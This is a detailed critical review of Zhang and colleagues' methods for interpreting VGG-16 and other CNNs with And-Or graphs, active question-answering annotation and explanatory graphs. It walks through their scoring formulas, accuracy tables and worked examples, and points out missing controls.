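$$\text{Score}(\ell)=\underset{\text{labelled for this template}}{\text{mean}}\Big[S(\ell)-5\min\{\lVert\hat p_\ell+\Delta_\ell-p^*\rVert^2,37^2\}\Big]+\underset{\text{all images}}{\text{mean}}\,S^{\text{unsup}}(\ell).$$

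The program scores candidate patterns across the filters and positions of each layer and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When several candidates lie close together in one feature map, it keeps only the best.

To decide how many patterns to keep in a layer, the program ranks the candidates and fits the curve $\alpha\exp[-(\beta\cdot\text{rank})^{0.5}]+\gamma$ to their scores. It then keeps the first $0.5/\beta$ of them, rounded up. At that rank the exponential has fallen to about 0.49, so the fitted score is roughly halfway between its highest value and its floor. If the scores fall slowly, with $\beta=0.001$ for example, the program keeps 500 patterns from that layer, regardless of how many a person could look through. Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule because graphs built with it usually performed reliably.

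With only one box per template, the position of the box has little influence on which patterns the program keeps. The average labelled centre is the single labelled centre $p^*$, so the two cancel in the spatial term, which then measures only how far the pattern moved from its ideal position in that photograph. The position of the head still matters through the penalty $0.4\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert^2$, which favours patterns close to the head, and the labelled photograph matters because the patterns should respond in it. But the score does not distinguish a pattern that follows the head when the head moves from one that responds to whatever usually occupies that area of the crop. With four boxes per template, the program can check this by comparing each pattern's estimates with four different head positions.

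### Accuracy with three and twelve boxes

Zhang and colleagues defined three templates for each part. They labelled either one or four examples of each template, giving three or twelve boxes per part, and used the remaining photographs for testing.

They gave the same boxes to nine other methods. One was Fast R-CNN, a detector that retrains VGG-16 on the labelled parts. Three were part models, two of them based on the deformable part model. Two picked filters with Simon and colleagues' method, and three classified patches of the photograph by their VGG-16 features. The percentages below show how often the predicted centre fell inside the true box, with the best baseline for each test.

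| Test | Boxes | And-Or graph | Best baseline | Difference in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL, head | 3 | 73.0 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 107% |
| PASCAL, torso | 3 | 87.7 | 68.6 | 19.1 | 28% |
| ILSVRC animals, head | 3 | 83.2 | 46.9 | 36.3 | 77% |
| ILSVRC animals, front legs | 3 | 71.2 | 40.6 | 30.6 | 75% |
| PASCAL, head | 12 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 20.6 | 38% |
| PASCAL, torso | 12 | 88.5 | 78.4 | 10.1 | 13% |
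| ILSVRC animals, head | 12 | 84.5 | 69.6 | 14.9 | 21% |

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of "about 13%–107%". These are relative gains from the table, where 88.5 is 13% higher than 78.4 and 73.0 is 107% higher than 35.3. In percentage points, the improvements range from 10.1 to 37.7. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Shot Mining Semantic Part Concepts in CNNs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2016), claimed 28% to 107%, and 28% matches the gain for torsos with three boxes.

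A relative gain looks large when the baseline is poor, and with three boxes some of the baselines were very poor. Two of the part models did not place a single sheep's head correctly. Three examples are very few for Fast R-CNN, which has a whole network to adjust. With twelve, its accuracy on PASCAL heads rose from 32.7% to 54.5%. The comparison therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the graph uses a handful of labels much better than these methods do.

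The predicted boxes were much less accurate than their centres. With three labels, only 29.2% of the head boxes on PASCAL overlapped the true box by at least half, though this was nearly twice Fast R-CNN's 15.5%. A box whose centre lies outside the true box can't reach that overlap, so in about 44% of the photographs the graph placed the centre correctly but the box overlapped too little. The fixed box size is an obvious reason, since a template uses the same size for a lamb with a large head and a ram with a small one. Fast R-CNN adjusts its boxes to the image, and with twelve labels it nearly matched the graph on this measure, scoring 31.3% against the graph's 34.6% on PASCAL heads and 53.6% against 55.0% on ILSVRC heads.

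On the CUB-200-2011 birds, the graph's normalized distance error for heads was 0.1115 with three boxes. The best baseline, the method of Simon and colleagues applied to a network without fine-tuning on birds, had an error of 0.2333. In a square crop 224 pixels wide, these errors are about 35 and 74 pixels. With twelve boxes, the graph's error fell to 0.0758, and the best baseline was Fast R-CNN at 0.2245. For torsos, the extra boxes reduced the graph's error only from 0.1388 to 0.1368.

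The extra boxes also helped only a little on the two sets of mammals and other animals, raising centre prediction by 2.1 points for PASCAL heads, 0.8 for PASCAL torsos and 1.3 for ILSVRC heads. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three boxes were already enough to identify most of the relevant units, and they recommend adding new templates instead of more examples of existing ones.

Some categories changed much more than the averages, however. Between three and twelve boxes, accuracy on armadillo heads rose from 42.9% to 74.7%, while accuracy on zebra heads dropped from 80.8% to 51.4%. The choice of photographs to label must matter a good deal. The bird results also suggest this. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues report an error of 0.1084 for a graph built from 20 boxes on randomly chosen birds, which is worse than the 0.0758 they had reported earlier for twelve. The 2018 paper is about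 how to choose better photographs to label.

### Reading a graph with thousands of patterns

Zhang and colleagues present the graph as an interpretable model of what the network's units represent. The toy face had a dozen possible configurations, which fitted in a small table. A template for a real head has an average of 4,575.8 latent patterns, and a head with three templates has about 13,700. The nine layers of VGG-16 that supply the units have a total of 3,840 filters, fewer than the patterns in a typical template. At one minute per pattern, going through a single template would take 76 hours.

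The graph is still a large reduction, since those nine layers have about 3.9 million units and a parse graph selects roughly one in 850 of them. It also organizes them so that a person can see which template the program chose for a photograph, which units it used to place the head, and how far each had moved. If the program mistakes a side view for a front view, the mistake is visible at the graph's second layer. The graph does not show whether the classifier relies on the same units.

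The latent patterns have no names, and a description such as "a corner of the nose" is an interpretation that someone gives to a pattern after looking at it. Zhang and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that even the difference in shape between two templates was often vague, so an annotator could assign a head to either one.

As evidence that the patterns have a clear meaning, the 2018 paper shows patches of photographs to which particular patterns gave high scores, and each pattern's patches do look alike. This evidence has the same weakness as judging a filter by its top ten images, and the pattern always selects some unit, whether or not a nose is there. Zhang and colleagues also used a second network to turn the selected activations back into an image, and they present the reconstructed animal heads as a sign of interpretability. Yet they warn in the 2018 paper that this method can't guarantee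 that the image reflects what the activations represent. Neither paper reports a test in which people named the patterns or judged whether a pattern kept its meaning from one photograph to the next.

Some patterns describe the head's surroundings, such as the neck. The neck is useful for locating a head because it is always next to one, and the scoring allows such patterns if they are not too far away. This helps a robot that has to find the head, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the template as a list of what the network has learned about heads, because the template doesn't mark which patterns belong to the head. The offsets help a little, since a pattern centred well outside the head's box is probably context. They are not much use near the edge of the box, because a receptive field in the upper layers can include both the head and the neck.

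This AND node is also looser than the one in an image grammar, which needs all its components. Here a pattern with no active unit in its square only lowers the total score by a few points. With thousands of patterns, any one of them could be missing from a photograph without much effect on where the program puts the head. This tolerance probably helps accuracy, especially when grass hides part of the muzzle. It also means that a template mostly adds up weighted evidence from many patterns, rather than describing how a head is put together.

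Evidence that a much smaller graph works nearly as well could answer the objection about size. If the 50 highest-scoring patterns located heads almost as accurately as all 4,576, a person could study those 50 and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues publish no accuracy figures for smaller graphs, so it is unclear how much of the graph the method needs.

### How much could position explain?

In a photograph cropped to the animal, the head tends to be in certain places, so a method could do fairly well by reusing the positions of the labelled heads. The torso results suggest this is a real concern. After three examples, one of the part models, which used no network, placed 92.8% of sheep torsos correctly, slightly more than the graph's 91.6%.

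The graph's design limits where it can find a head. A pattern's offset is the average labelled centre minus the pattern's ideal position, so a pattern that stays at its ideal position gives the average labelled centre as its estimate, whatever the photograph shows. A pattern can move only within its square, so its estimate can't be more than about 37 pixels from that centre horizontally or vertically. The best compromise between such estimates must lie in the same area. Each template can therefore find a head only within a square about 75 pixels wide, centred on the average position of the heads that people labelled for it. The squares of three templates cover at most about a third of the crop.

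The activations determine where in the square the head is and which template to use. Their influence depends on their weight in the score relative to position, which is hard to work out from the published formulas. According to Zhang and colleagues, positions are in image coordinates. If the formulas use pixels without any rescaling, then moving one unit sideways in the last layer, a distance of 16 pixels, lowers the score by 16²/3, or about 85 points, and the normalized activation would have to be 57 higher there to make up for it. Units would then hardly ever move, and the graph would nearly always predict the average labelled centre of one of its templates. The code may well rescale the distances, but neither paper mentions this, and both describe the activations only as "normalized".

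Two controls would help settle the question. The first uses no network and always predicts the average centre of the labelled boxes. Any accuracy the graph has beyond this must come from the activations. The second builds the same graph on a VGG-16 with random weights, which would still respond differently to edges, fur and empty sky. Comparing it with the trained network would show how much the result depends on what the network learned.

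Neither control is among the nine baselines of the 2017 paper or the thirteen of the 2018 paper, and those baselines can't replace the controls. For instance, the classifiers based on image patches classified each patch by its appearance and searched the whole crop, so the graph's advantage over them could come from better features, from rough information about where the part is, or from both.

The larger gain from twelve boxes for bird heads doesn't settle this either. A method that used only position would also improve, because the average of four labelled positions is a better guess than a single one.

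Position alone is unlikely to explain everything, because animals photographed from the side may face left or right. If horses in the test photographs face each way about equally often, any fixed guess near one side of the crop will miss about half of the heads, yet the graph placed 77.1% of them correctly with three boxes. The activations presumably helped it choose the right template. That would be evidence that they carry information about which way a horse is facing, but not that thousands of separate patterns correspond to pieces of its head.

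## Growing the graph by asking people about poorly explained images

*Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) lets the program choose which photographs people label, instead of picking them at random. Twenty random photographs of birds may include fifteen perched in profile and none with its head turned back to preen. The boxes people draw on those fifteen add much the same information, and the program still can't find the head of a preening bird. The program starts without a graph and builds one up after each useful answer, while the network stays frozen. The 2018 paper uses the same procedure, and Zhang and colleagues published a later version in a journal in 2021.

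### One question at a time

For a sheep's head, the program runs the current graph on every unlabelled photograph of a sheep and gives each one a template, a predicted box and an overall score. It then picks one photograph and shows the prediction to a person, who gives one of five answers.

| Answer | What the person adds | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Template and box are both correct | Nothing | None |
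| Template is correct, box is wrong | The true box | Refines that template |
| Template and box are both wrong | The true box, the right template, and whether the animal is flipped | Refines the right template |
| The head has a new appearance | The true box | Adds a template |
| The photograph shows no head | Nothing | None |

To refine a template, the program repeats its search for latent patterns with the new box included. For a new template, it runs a separate search. The program then parses the remaining photographs again and picks the next one.

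Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of "blind spot" that the questions should uncover. In the first, the network produces activations that no pattern in the graph uses yet, which could belong to a head that looks unfamiliar. In the second, the graph already has a template for the head, but its patterns are inaccurate. A person can help with either problem without knowing anything about filters, and the annotators in these experiments had no training.

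### Predicting which label will help most

The program compares two probabilities for each photograph $I$. The expected probability $P$ that it shows a head comes from people's answers. It is 1 if a person has confirmed a head, 0 if a person has said there is none, and otherwise the fraction of photographs confirmed so far. The estimated probability $Q$ comes from the graph's score $S(I)$:

$$Q(y{=}{+}1\mid I)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp[\beta S(I)],$$

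where $y=+1$ means that the head is present, and $\beta$ and $Z$ are scaling constants. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over all $N$ photographs:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_I\sum_{y=\pm1}P(y\mid I)\log\frac{P(y\mid I)}{Q(y\mid I)}.$$

A photograph that certainly shows a head adds 0.11 to the sum if the graph's estimate is 0.9, and 0.69 if the estimate is 0.5.

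The program has to predict how much a label will help before anyone draws it. Suppose a person labels photograph $J$. The program assumes that $J$'s score will rise to $\bar S$, the average score of the labelled photographs, and that similar photographs will get part of the same increase:

$$S^{\text{new}}(I)=S(I)+\big[\bar S-S(J)\big]\,e^{-4\,d(I,J)}.$$

The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the two photographs' activations in the last convolutional layer, with more weight on units that score well across the whole set. It runs from 0 to 1. Photograph $J$ itself gets the full increase, a photograph at distance 0.25 gets 37% of it, and one at distance 1 gets only 2%. If the current graph assigns two photographs to different templates, the program treats the distance between them as infinite, so labeling one gives no increase to the other.

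Nearly every photograph in these sets shows the part, so Zhang and colleagues drop the terms for $y=-1$. The logarithm of the new estimate divided by the old one is then just $\beta$ times the change in score, and $Z$ cancels. The predicted reduction in loss becomes

$$\text{gain}(J)\;\propto\;\big[\bar S-S(J)\big]\sum_I P(y{=}{+}1\mid I)\,e^{-4\,d(I,J)}.$$

So the divergence reduces to a simple product: how far $J$ scores below the labelled average, multiplied by roughly how many photographs resemble it. (The formula can't choose the first photograph, because there is no labelled average yet. Neither paper gives a separate rule for it.)

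In an example with invented numbers, the labelled sheep have an average score of 10. Three unlabelled photographs, A, B and C, remain. All are certain to show a head, and the graph assigns them to the same template. A and B show grazing sheep and are 0.1 apart. C shows a sheep looking back over its shoulder and is 0.6 from each of the others. For brevity, the sums omit the labelled photographs.

| Photograph | Score | Shortfall | Sum of similarities | Gain |
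|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1 + 0.67 + 0.09 = 1.76 | 10.6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 + 0.67 + 0.09 = 1.76 | 8.8 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 1 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.18 | 9.5 |

The program asks about A first, even though C has the lowest score, because a label for A should also raise B's score. If the prediction is right, A rises to 10, B to 9.0 and C to 2.5. Asking about B would then gain 1.1 and asking about C would gain 8.1, so the program asks about C next.

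Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the program spends little effort on rare poses. A set of hundreds of photographs may contain so many common poses that the program never asks about C. The way the program uses templates can also cause problems. Suppose the graph has no template for grazing sheep and assigns A to the front view and B to the side view. The program then treats A and B as unrelated, although they show the same new pose, and asks about C first.

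### The cost in boxes and questions

The table gives normalized distances. Fast R-CNN here is the stronger of two versions that Zhang and colleagues tested. They trained it first on boxes around whole animals and then on the part boxes.

| Test | Method | Boxes | Questions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, forehead | Graph, chosen photographs | 10 | 28 | 0.0626 |
| CUB, forehead | Graph, chosen photographs | 20 | 112 | 0.0434 |
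| CUB, forehead | Graph, random photographs | 20 | none | 0.1084 |
| CUB, forehead | Fast R-CNN | 60 | none | 0.1989 |
| PASCAL, head | Graph, chosen photographs | 10 | 14.7 | 0.148 |
| PASCAL, head | Fast R-CNN | 30 | none | 0.161 |
| PASCAL, neck | Graph, chosen photographs | 10 | 24.5 | 0.152 |
| PASCAL, neck | Fast R-CNN | 30 | none | 0.244 |
| PASCAL, nose, muzzle or beak | Graph, chosen photographs | 10 | 23.8 | 0.164 |
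| PASCAL, nose, muzzle or beak | Fast R-CNN | 30 | none | 0.297 |
| ILSVRC animals, head | Graph, chosen photographs | 10 | not reported | 0.1126 |
| ILSVRC animals, head | Graph, chosen photographs | 30 | not reported | 0.0909 |
| ILSVRC animals, head | Fast R-CNN | 30 | none | 0.1045 |

The comparison with random photographs on CUB is the best test of whether the questions help, because both methods use the same kind of graph. With twenty boxes, the error falls from about 34 pixels to 14 in a square crop 224 pixels wide.

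The two graphs needed the same number of boxes but different amounts of work. People draw a box for only three of the five possible answers, so 92 of the 112 questions must have been answered "correct" or "no head". The first ten boxes took an average of 2.8 questions each, and the next ten took 8.4.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to draw a box compared with glancing at a prediction. Ten boxes and 28 glances take less time than twenty random boxes if drawing a box takes more than 2.8 times as long as a glance. That seems likely, and the error is also much lower (0.0626 against 0.1084), so the first ten boxes are a clear success. With twenty boxes, the added questions always make the process slower than drawing twenty random boxes. If a box takes as long as five glances, 112 glances take as long as another 22 random boxes. The fair comparison would then be with a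 graph built from about 42 random boxes, which neither paper includes.

The program could have taken this effort into account. *Mining Deep And-Or Object Structures via Cost-Sensitive Question-Answer-Based Active Annotations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a related system that weighs the expected gain of each question against human labour and computing time. Its nine-layer graph describes web images with hand-designed features instead of a frozen network. The formula for the frozen VGG-16 doesn't include labour or computing time, so it ranks a photograph the same way whether the answer is likely to be a new template or just "correct".

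On PASCAL, the graph leads Fast R-CNN clearly on necks and noses but only slightly on heads. On the ILSVRC animals, Fast R-CNN with 30 boxes is slightly more accurate than the graph with ten. With 30 boxes each, the graph leads on average, but not for every animal. Its error on sheep heads is 0.1260, twice Fast R-CNN's 0.0622, while on monkeys it is 0.0490 against 0.0855. Zhang and colleagues also claim that 11 boxes beat Fast R-CNN with 60. (Both papers' conclusions attribute this to ILSVRC, but the plot they cite is for PASCAL heads.)

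In these comparisons, both the model and the choice of photographs differ, and neither paper reports how well Fast R-CNN alone would do with the boxes collected by asking questions. The CUB comparison may also be an unusually difficult test for Fast R-CNN. Its error there with 60 boxes is nearly twice its error on ILSVRC bird heads with 30 (0.1989 against 0.1043), perhaps because a forehead is a small region without clear edges.

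The graph's fixed box sizes remain a weakness. For the test that requires an overlap of at least half, Zhang and colleagues added a Fast R-CNN, trained on the boxes from the questions, to adjust each predicted box.

| Method | Boxes | PASCAL | ILSVRC animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with Fast R-CNN | 10 | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Graph with Fast R-CNN | 20 | 47.2% | 64.9% |
| Graph with Fast R-CNN | 30 | 50.5% | 71.1% |
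| Fast R-CNN alone | 30 | 45.7% | 68.6% |

With equal numbers of boxes, the combination leads by only 4.8 and 2.5 points. It also depends on a second network whose weights are not frozen, so these figures are less informative about the frozen network's units than the distances are.

### Sixteen versions of a head

The graph grows mostly by adding templates. These are averages for the PASCAL animals, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

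| Boxes | Templates | Patterns per template | Patterns in the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.15 | 3,791.5 | about 11,900 |
| 10 | 5.95 | 3,804.8 | about 22,600 |
| 20 | 11.16 | 3,778.3 | about 42,200 |
| 30 | 15.83 | 3,837.3 | about 60,700 |

Zhang and colleagues expect early questions to uncover new templates and later ones to refine them. The shift is slow, as the share of boxes that started a new template fell only from 63% in the first five to 46% in the last five. Annotators often found the boundary between two templates vague, so it is uncertain how much of this reflects real differences between heads.

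After 30 boxes, the average template has fewer than two of them. The program favours patterns close to the head, and with so few boxes, a single one largely determines the head position it uses. One unusual example can therefore affect which patterns the program keeps.

More templates also let the program search more of the crop. Each template can find a head only within a square about 75 pixels wide, roughly a ninth of the crop's area, so nine or more could together cover all of it. This wider coverage could account for some of the improvement over random photographs, but checking that would require the number of templates in the random graph, which neither paper reports.

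### How much of the activation the graph uses

Accuracy doesn't show how much of the network's activity the graph accounts for, so Zhang and colleagues also measured this on the CUB birds. They ran the graph on a photograph and took only the units that the chosen template selected. For all units $V$ in a layer and the selected units $V'$, they computed

$$\text{energy share}=\frac{\sum_{v\in V'}a_v}{\sum_{v\in V}a_v},$$

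where $a_v$ is a unit's activation divided by the average for its feature map. They also compared the mean activation of the selected units with the mean of the whole layer, and counted how many patterns had a unit above that mean. They publish the results as curves for each layer and number of boxes, without giving the values in the text.

The energy share will be small unless the selected units are extremely active. A template selects at most about 3,800 of the 3.9 million units, or 0.1%. Even if these were ten times as active as the average unit, they would account for only about 1% of the activation. A small share wouldn't count against the graph, because much of the remaining activation responds to the bird's body, the branch and the sky. Even a large share wouldn't show that the classifier relies on the selected units.

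The count of patterns with an above-average unit could be high by chance. Each pattern's unit is chosen from about 95, using a score that favours active units. If one unit in five were above average and the units varied independently, a square of 95 would almost always contain one. The real chance is lower because neighbouring units vary together and position also affects the choice. Still, a high count means little without the same count for squares placed at random in the same feature maps, which the 2018 paper doesn't report.

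### Reasons for a low score

In these papers, an "unexplained" photograph is one that scores low under the current graph. Zhang and colleagues assume that unexplained activations may indicate a new template, but a low score has other possible causes.

A photograph may get a low score because a fence hides half of the sheep's head. Every pattern without an active unit gets a response of −4.5, so if the fence leaves 500 patterns without one, they contribute −2,250 to the score, even if the pose is ordinary. The head may also be out of view. The related graph that Zhang, Wu and colleagues built from web images has an "invisible" option for each part, but the graph on VGG-16 has none, so it selects a head template anyway and gives the photograph a low score. The graph itself may also be at fault, if an odd first example led the program to keep patterns that fit few other sheep.

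The question counts on CUB suggest that the graph often finds the part correctly even in photographs with low scores. Most bird photographs show the forehead, so the 92 questions that produced no box probably ended mainly with "correct". The program had ranked these photographs as the most useful to ask about, but a "correct" answer doesn't change the graph, so similar photographs keep their low scores and stay near the top of the list. This may be why the second ten boxes needed so many questions. The papers report only the total number of questions. A count of each type of answer would show how often a low score led to a new template.

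The score depends on how well the activations fit the graph's patterns and positions, not on the network's final answer, so a low score also doesn't mean that the classifier has trouble with the photograph. VGG-16 could classify the photograph as a sheep with high confidence even though the graph fails to find the head.

A wrong match can also score high. If the graph identifies a pale rump as a white head, and the activations happen to fit, the photograph may score above the labelled average. Its predicted gain is then negative, so the program won't ask about it while any photograph with a positive gain remains. People therefore see mostly photographs that the graph fits badly, and high-scoring mistakes can go uncorrected for many rounds of questions.

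## The explanatory graph: dividing a filter's activations among parts

The patterns in an And-Or graph can be chosen only after someone has drawn a box around a part, such as a head. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) reversed this order in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*. Their program first divides each filter's activations among a set of patterns, using only photographs cropped to the animal, and people name the patterns afterwards. In the resulting *explanatory graph*, each node is one pattern of one filter, and each link connects a pattern to another in the layer above. If a filter responds to both the head and the neck of a horse, each should have its own node.

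The method assumes that a filter's response to a real part has a consistent position relative to other filters' responses. If one filter responds to a horse's ear, for example, others should respond to its face, and the ear should lie in about the same direction and at about the same distance from the face in every photograph. A response to a wisp of straw has no such consistent position. The program therefore looks for activations whose relative positions stay steady, and treats the rest as noise or texture.

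### A mixture model for one feature map

Zhang and colleagues treat a feature map as a scatter of points. Each unit $x$ contributes $F(x)=\max\{f_x,0\}$ points at its position in the photograph, where $f_x$ is its normalized activation. For example, a unit with a normalized activation of 3 counts as three points, and a unit with a negative activation counts as none.

The program explains these points with a *mixture model*, in which every point comes from one of several overlapping sources. Each pattern is a source, and there is one more for noise. The probability of all the activations $X$ in a layer is

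$$P(X\mid R,\theta)=\prod_x\Big\{\sum_{V}P(V)\,P(p_x\mid V,R,\theta)\Big\}^{F(x)},$$

where $p_x$ is the unit's position and the sum runs over the noise source and the patterns $V$ of the filter that $x$ belongs to. $R$ holds the positions already found for patterns in the layer above, and $\theta$ is what the program has to learn. If a filter has $N$ patterns, every source has the same prior probability, $1/(N+1)$.

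Each pattern has $M=15$ "parents" in the layer above, which predict where it should be:

$$P(p_x\mid V,R,\theta)=\gamma\prod_{V'}\mathcal N\big(p_x\mid \mu_V-\mu_{V'}+p_{V'},\ \sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/M}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a pattern's usual position, $p_{V'}$ is the position of parent $V'$ in this photograph, $\mathcal N$ is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. For the noise source, the probability is $\gamma\tau$ everywhere, with $\tau=0.1$.

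The product of these bells is itself a bell. If all the links have the same spread, its centre is

$$\mu_V+\frac1M\sum_{V'}(p_{V'}-\mu_{V'}),$$

the pattern's usual position plus the average shift of its parents. If the face lies ten pixels further left than usual, the program expects the ear ten pixels further left as well. When the spreads differ, the tighter links count for more.

To locate a pattern in a photograph, the program picks the unit in the map of the pattern's filter with the highest value of $F(x)\,P(p_x\mid V,R,\theta)$, which is the strength of the response multiplied by how well the unit's position fits. The search has no fixed border, unlike the search in the And-Or graph on VGG-16, which is limited to squares, but a distant unit would need a very large activation to be chosen.

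### Learning from the top layer down

The program learns each pattern's usual position and its parents, starting with the highest convolutional layer in the graph. Patterns in that layer have no parents, so the program models each one's position as a bell curve centered on a fixed point in the crop. It then locates these patterns in every training photograph and moves to the layer beneath.

1. Give every pattern a random usual position and no parents.
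2. For each active unit, calculate how much of its activation each pattern, and the noise source, probably accounts for.
3. Move each pattern's usual position towards the units it accounts for.
4. For each pattern, use a greedy search to choose the 15 parents that make the activations in all the photographs most probable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 rounds.

This is a form of expectation–maximization, a general way to fit a mixture without knowing which source produced which point. The update in step 3 is

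$$\mu_V\leftarrow\mu_V+\eta\sum_{I,x}P(V\mid p_x,R,\theta)\,F(x)\,\frac{\partial\log P(p_x,V\mid R,\theta)}{\partial\mu_V},$$

where $I$ runs over the photographs and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For a bell curve, the derivative points from the pattern's expected position towards the unit and grows with the distance between them. A strongly active unit therefore pulls harder than a weak one, and a unit that some other source explains hardly pulls at all.

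This loop uses no part labels and doesn't change the network's weights. However, as with the And-Or graphs, Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the VGG-16 before freezing it.

### An ear, a neck and some straw

Suppose a filter responds to both the ear and the neck of a horse. In this invented example, positions are steps along a single row, and the filter has two patterns, A and B, whose only parent is a face pattern. Every bell curve has a standard deviation of 2 steps and a height of 1, and the noise source has a height of 0.1 everywhere.

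The face is usually at position 12, but in this photograph it is at 14. The program therefore shifts the expected position of each pattern two steps to the right. A's usual position starts at 6 and B's at 13, so their expected positions in this photograph are 8 and 15.

| Active unit | Position | Activation | Share for A | Share for B | Share for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 10 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
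| Neck | 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Straw | 28 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At the ear, the height of A's bell is $e^{-2^2/8}=0.61$ and the height of B's is $e^{-5^2/8}=0.04$. The two heights and the noise add up to 0.75, and dividing each height by this total gives the shares in the first row.

For simplicity, each pattern here jumps to the weighted average of its units instead of taking a small step. Nearly all of A's weight is on the ear, so its expected position becomes 10. B has a weight of 6 × 0.06 = 0.35 on the ear and 4 × 0.90 = 3.59 on the neck, so it moves to 15.5, and a second round takes it to 15.8. Subtracting the face's shift of two steps leaves usual positions of about 8 for A and 13.8 for B. The straw has no effect on either pattern, because the noise source accounts for it.

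In a new photograph, the face is at 9, three steps left of its usual position, so the program predicts A at 5 and B at 10.8. The filter's activation is 3 at position 5, 5 at position 12 and 9 at position 20, where there is more straw. A scores highest at 5, and B scores 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 at position 12 and almost nothing at 20. The program finds the ear and the neck, whereas choosing the filter's highest activation would have selected the straw.

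### 61,440 patterns for one animal

That example had exactly as many patterns as parts. In practice, Zhang and colleagues fix the number of patterns in advance. For VGG-16 they used four of the 13 convolutional layers, each with 512 filters.

| Convolutional layer | Units per feature map | Patterns per filter | Patterns in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 28 × 28 | 40 | 20,480 |
| 10th | 28 × 28 | 40 | 20,480 |
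| 12th | 14 × 14 | 20 | 10,240 |
| 13th | 14 × 14 | 20 | 10,240 |

The graph for one kind of animal has 61,440 patterns. The four layers have about a million units, so there is one pattern for every 16 units, and one for every ten in the top two layers. Each of the 51,200 patterns below the top layer has 15 parents, which makes 768,000 links. When Zhang and colleagues drew such a graph, they showed only 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' links.

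They also built graphs for residual networks with 50 and 152 layers (ResNet-50 and ResNet-152), using three layers of each. These layers have 128, 256 and 512 filters, with 40, 20 and 10 patterns per filter respectively, for a total of 15,360 patterns. A fourth network was the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a model that learns to compress and recreate images.

The method doesn't determine how many types of pattern a filter holds, which is the paper's opening question. Each filter in the 13th layer gets 20 patterns, whether it responds to one part or to ten. If the ear-and-neck filter had four patterns, two of them might represent the ear, and another might represent the straw if the straw regularly appeared in the same place. The published procedure has no step for merging duplicates. Each pattern also belongs to a single filter, so a part gets no node of its own if the network represents it only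 through a combination of filters, as is assumed in sparse dictionary methods.

### Patterns separated only by position

The model's only information about a part's appearance is the filter's activation, which all of that filter's patterns share. The ear pattern and the neck pattern therefore differ only in their expected positions.

The method can fail when some animals face left and others face right. Suppose a filter responds to both the head and the tail of a horse, and half the horses face left. A pattern on the left of the crop may collect heads from half the photographs and tails from the rest, the kind of mixture the method is supposed to separate. The parent patterns help only a little, because they can shift the expected position but can't mirror it.

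Zhang and colleagues say that a link represents both co-activation and a spatial relationship, but the formula uses only the parent's position. The program gives every parent a position in every photograph, however weak its response, so a face hidden behind a fence influences the ear's expected position as much as a clearly visible one. Co-activation matters indirectly, because a parent that is often missing will be assigned odd positions and predict badly, so the program is less likely to choose it.

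How much activation the model assigns to noise depends on the unit of distance, which the paper doesn't give. If distances are in pixels, a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 has a peak density of 0.0004, about 250 times lower than $\tau=0.1$, so the model would treat nearly everything as noise. If distances are fractions of the width of a 224-pixel crop, the same Gaussian has a peak density of 20, 200 times higher than $\tau$, and only activations far from every pattern would count as noise. The code presumably uses something like the second scale. Zhang and colleagues list filtering out noise as one of the method's benefits, but they don't report what share of the activations ended up as noise.

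### Does a pattern keep to one part?

Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways, both on networks trained or fine-tuned on the CUB-200-2011 birds. In the first test, people judged patterns from the graph's second layer, which for VGG-16 corresponds to the tenth convolutional layer. For each pattern, the program kept the highest-scoring photographs that together held about 30% of the pattern's total score. Raters then counted how many of the regions the pattern had picked in these photographs showed the same part. If 16 of 20 regions show a beak, the pattern's *purity* is 80%. The raters did the same for the raw filters, once with the whole active area of the feature map and once with only its highest peak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patterns represent parts much more meaningfully than raw filters do.

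The comparison favours the patterns because it compares all the filters in a layer with only the highest-scoring patterns. Zhang and colleagues averaged purity over every filter, then took the same number of patterns, which in VGG-16 means the top 512 of 20,480, or 2.5%.

The second test needs no raters. CUB has marked positions for the head, back and tail of each bird. For each photograph, one measures the distance from the pattern's position to each of these landmarks and divides it by the image's diagonal. The *location instability* is the average of the three standard deviations,

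$$\tfrac13\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d^{\text{head}})}+\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d^{\text{back}})}+\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d^{\text{tail}})}\Big).$$

A pattern that always picks out the beak should stay at nearly the same distance from the head. Its distance from the tail will vary more as the bird bends, so even a perfect beak detector would not score exactly zero.

| Network | Raw filters | Patterns | Reduction |
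|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

In a square crop 224 pixels wide, the VGG-16 figures correspond to about 44 pixels for raw filters and 20 for patterns. An older method that extracts recurring patches from photographs scored 0.1341, so the raw filters were no more stable than those patches. The filter-picking method of Simon and colleagues scored 0.2291.

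### How much of the stability comes from the network?

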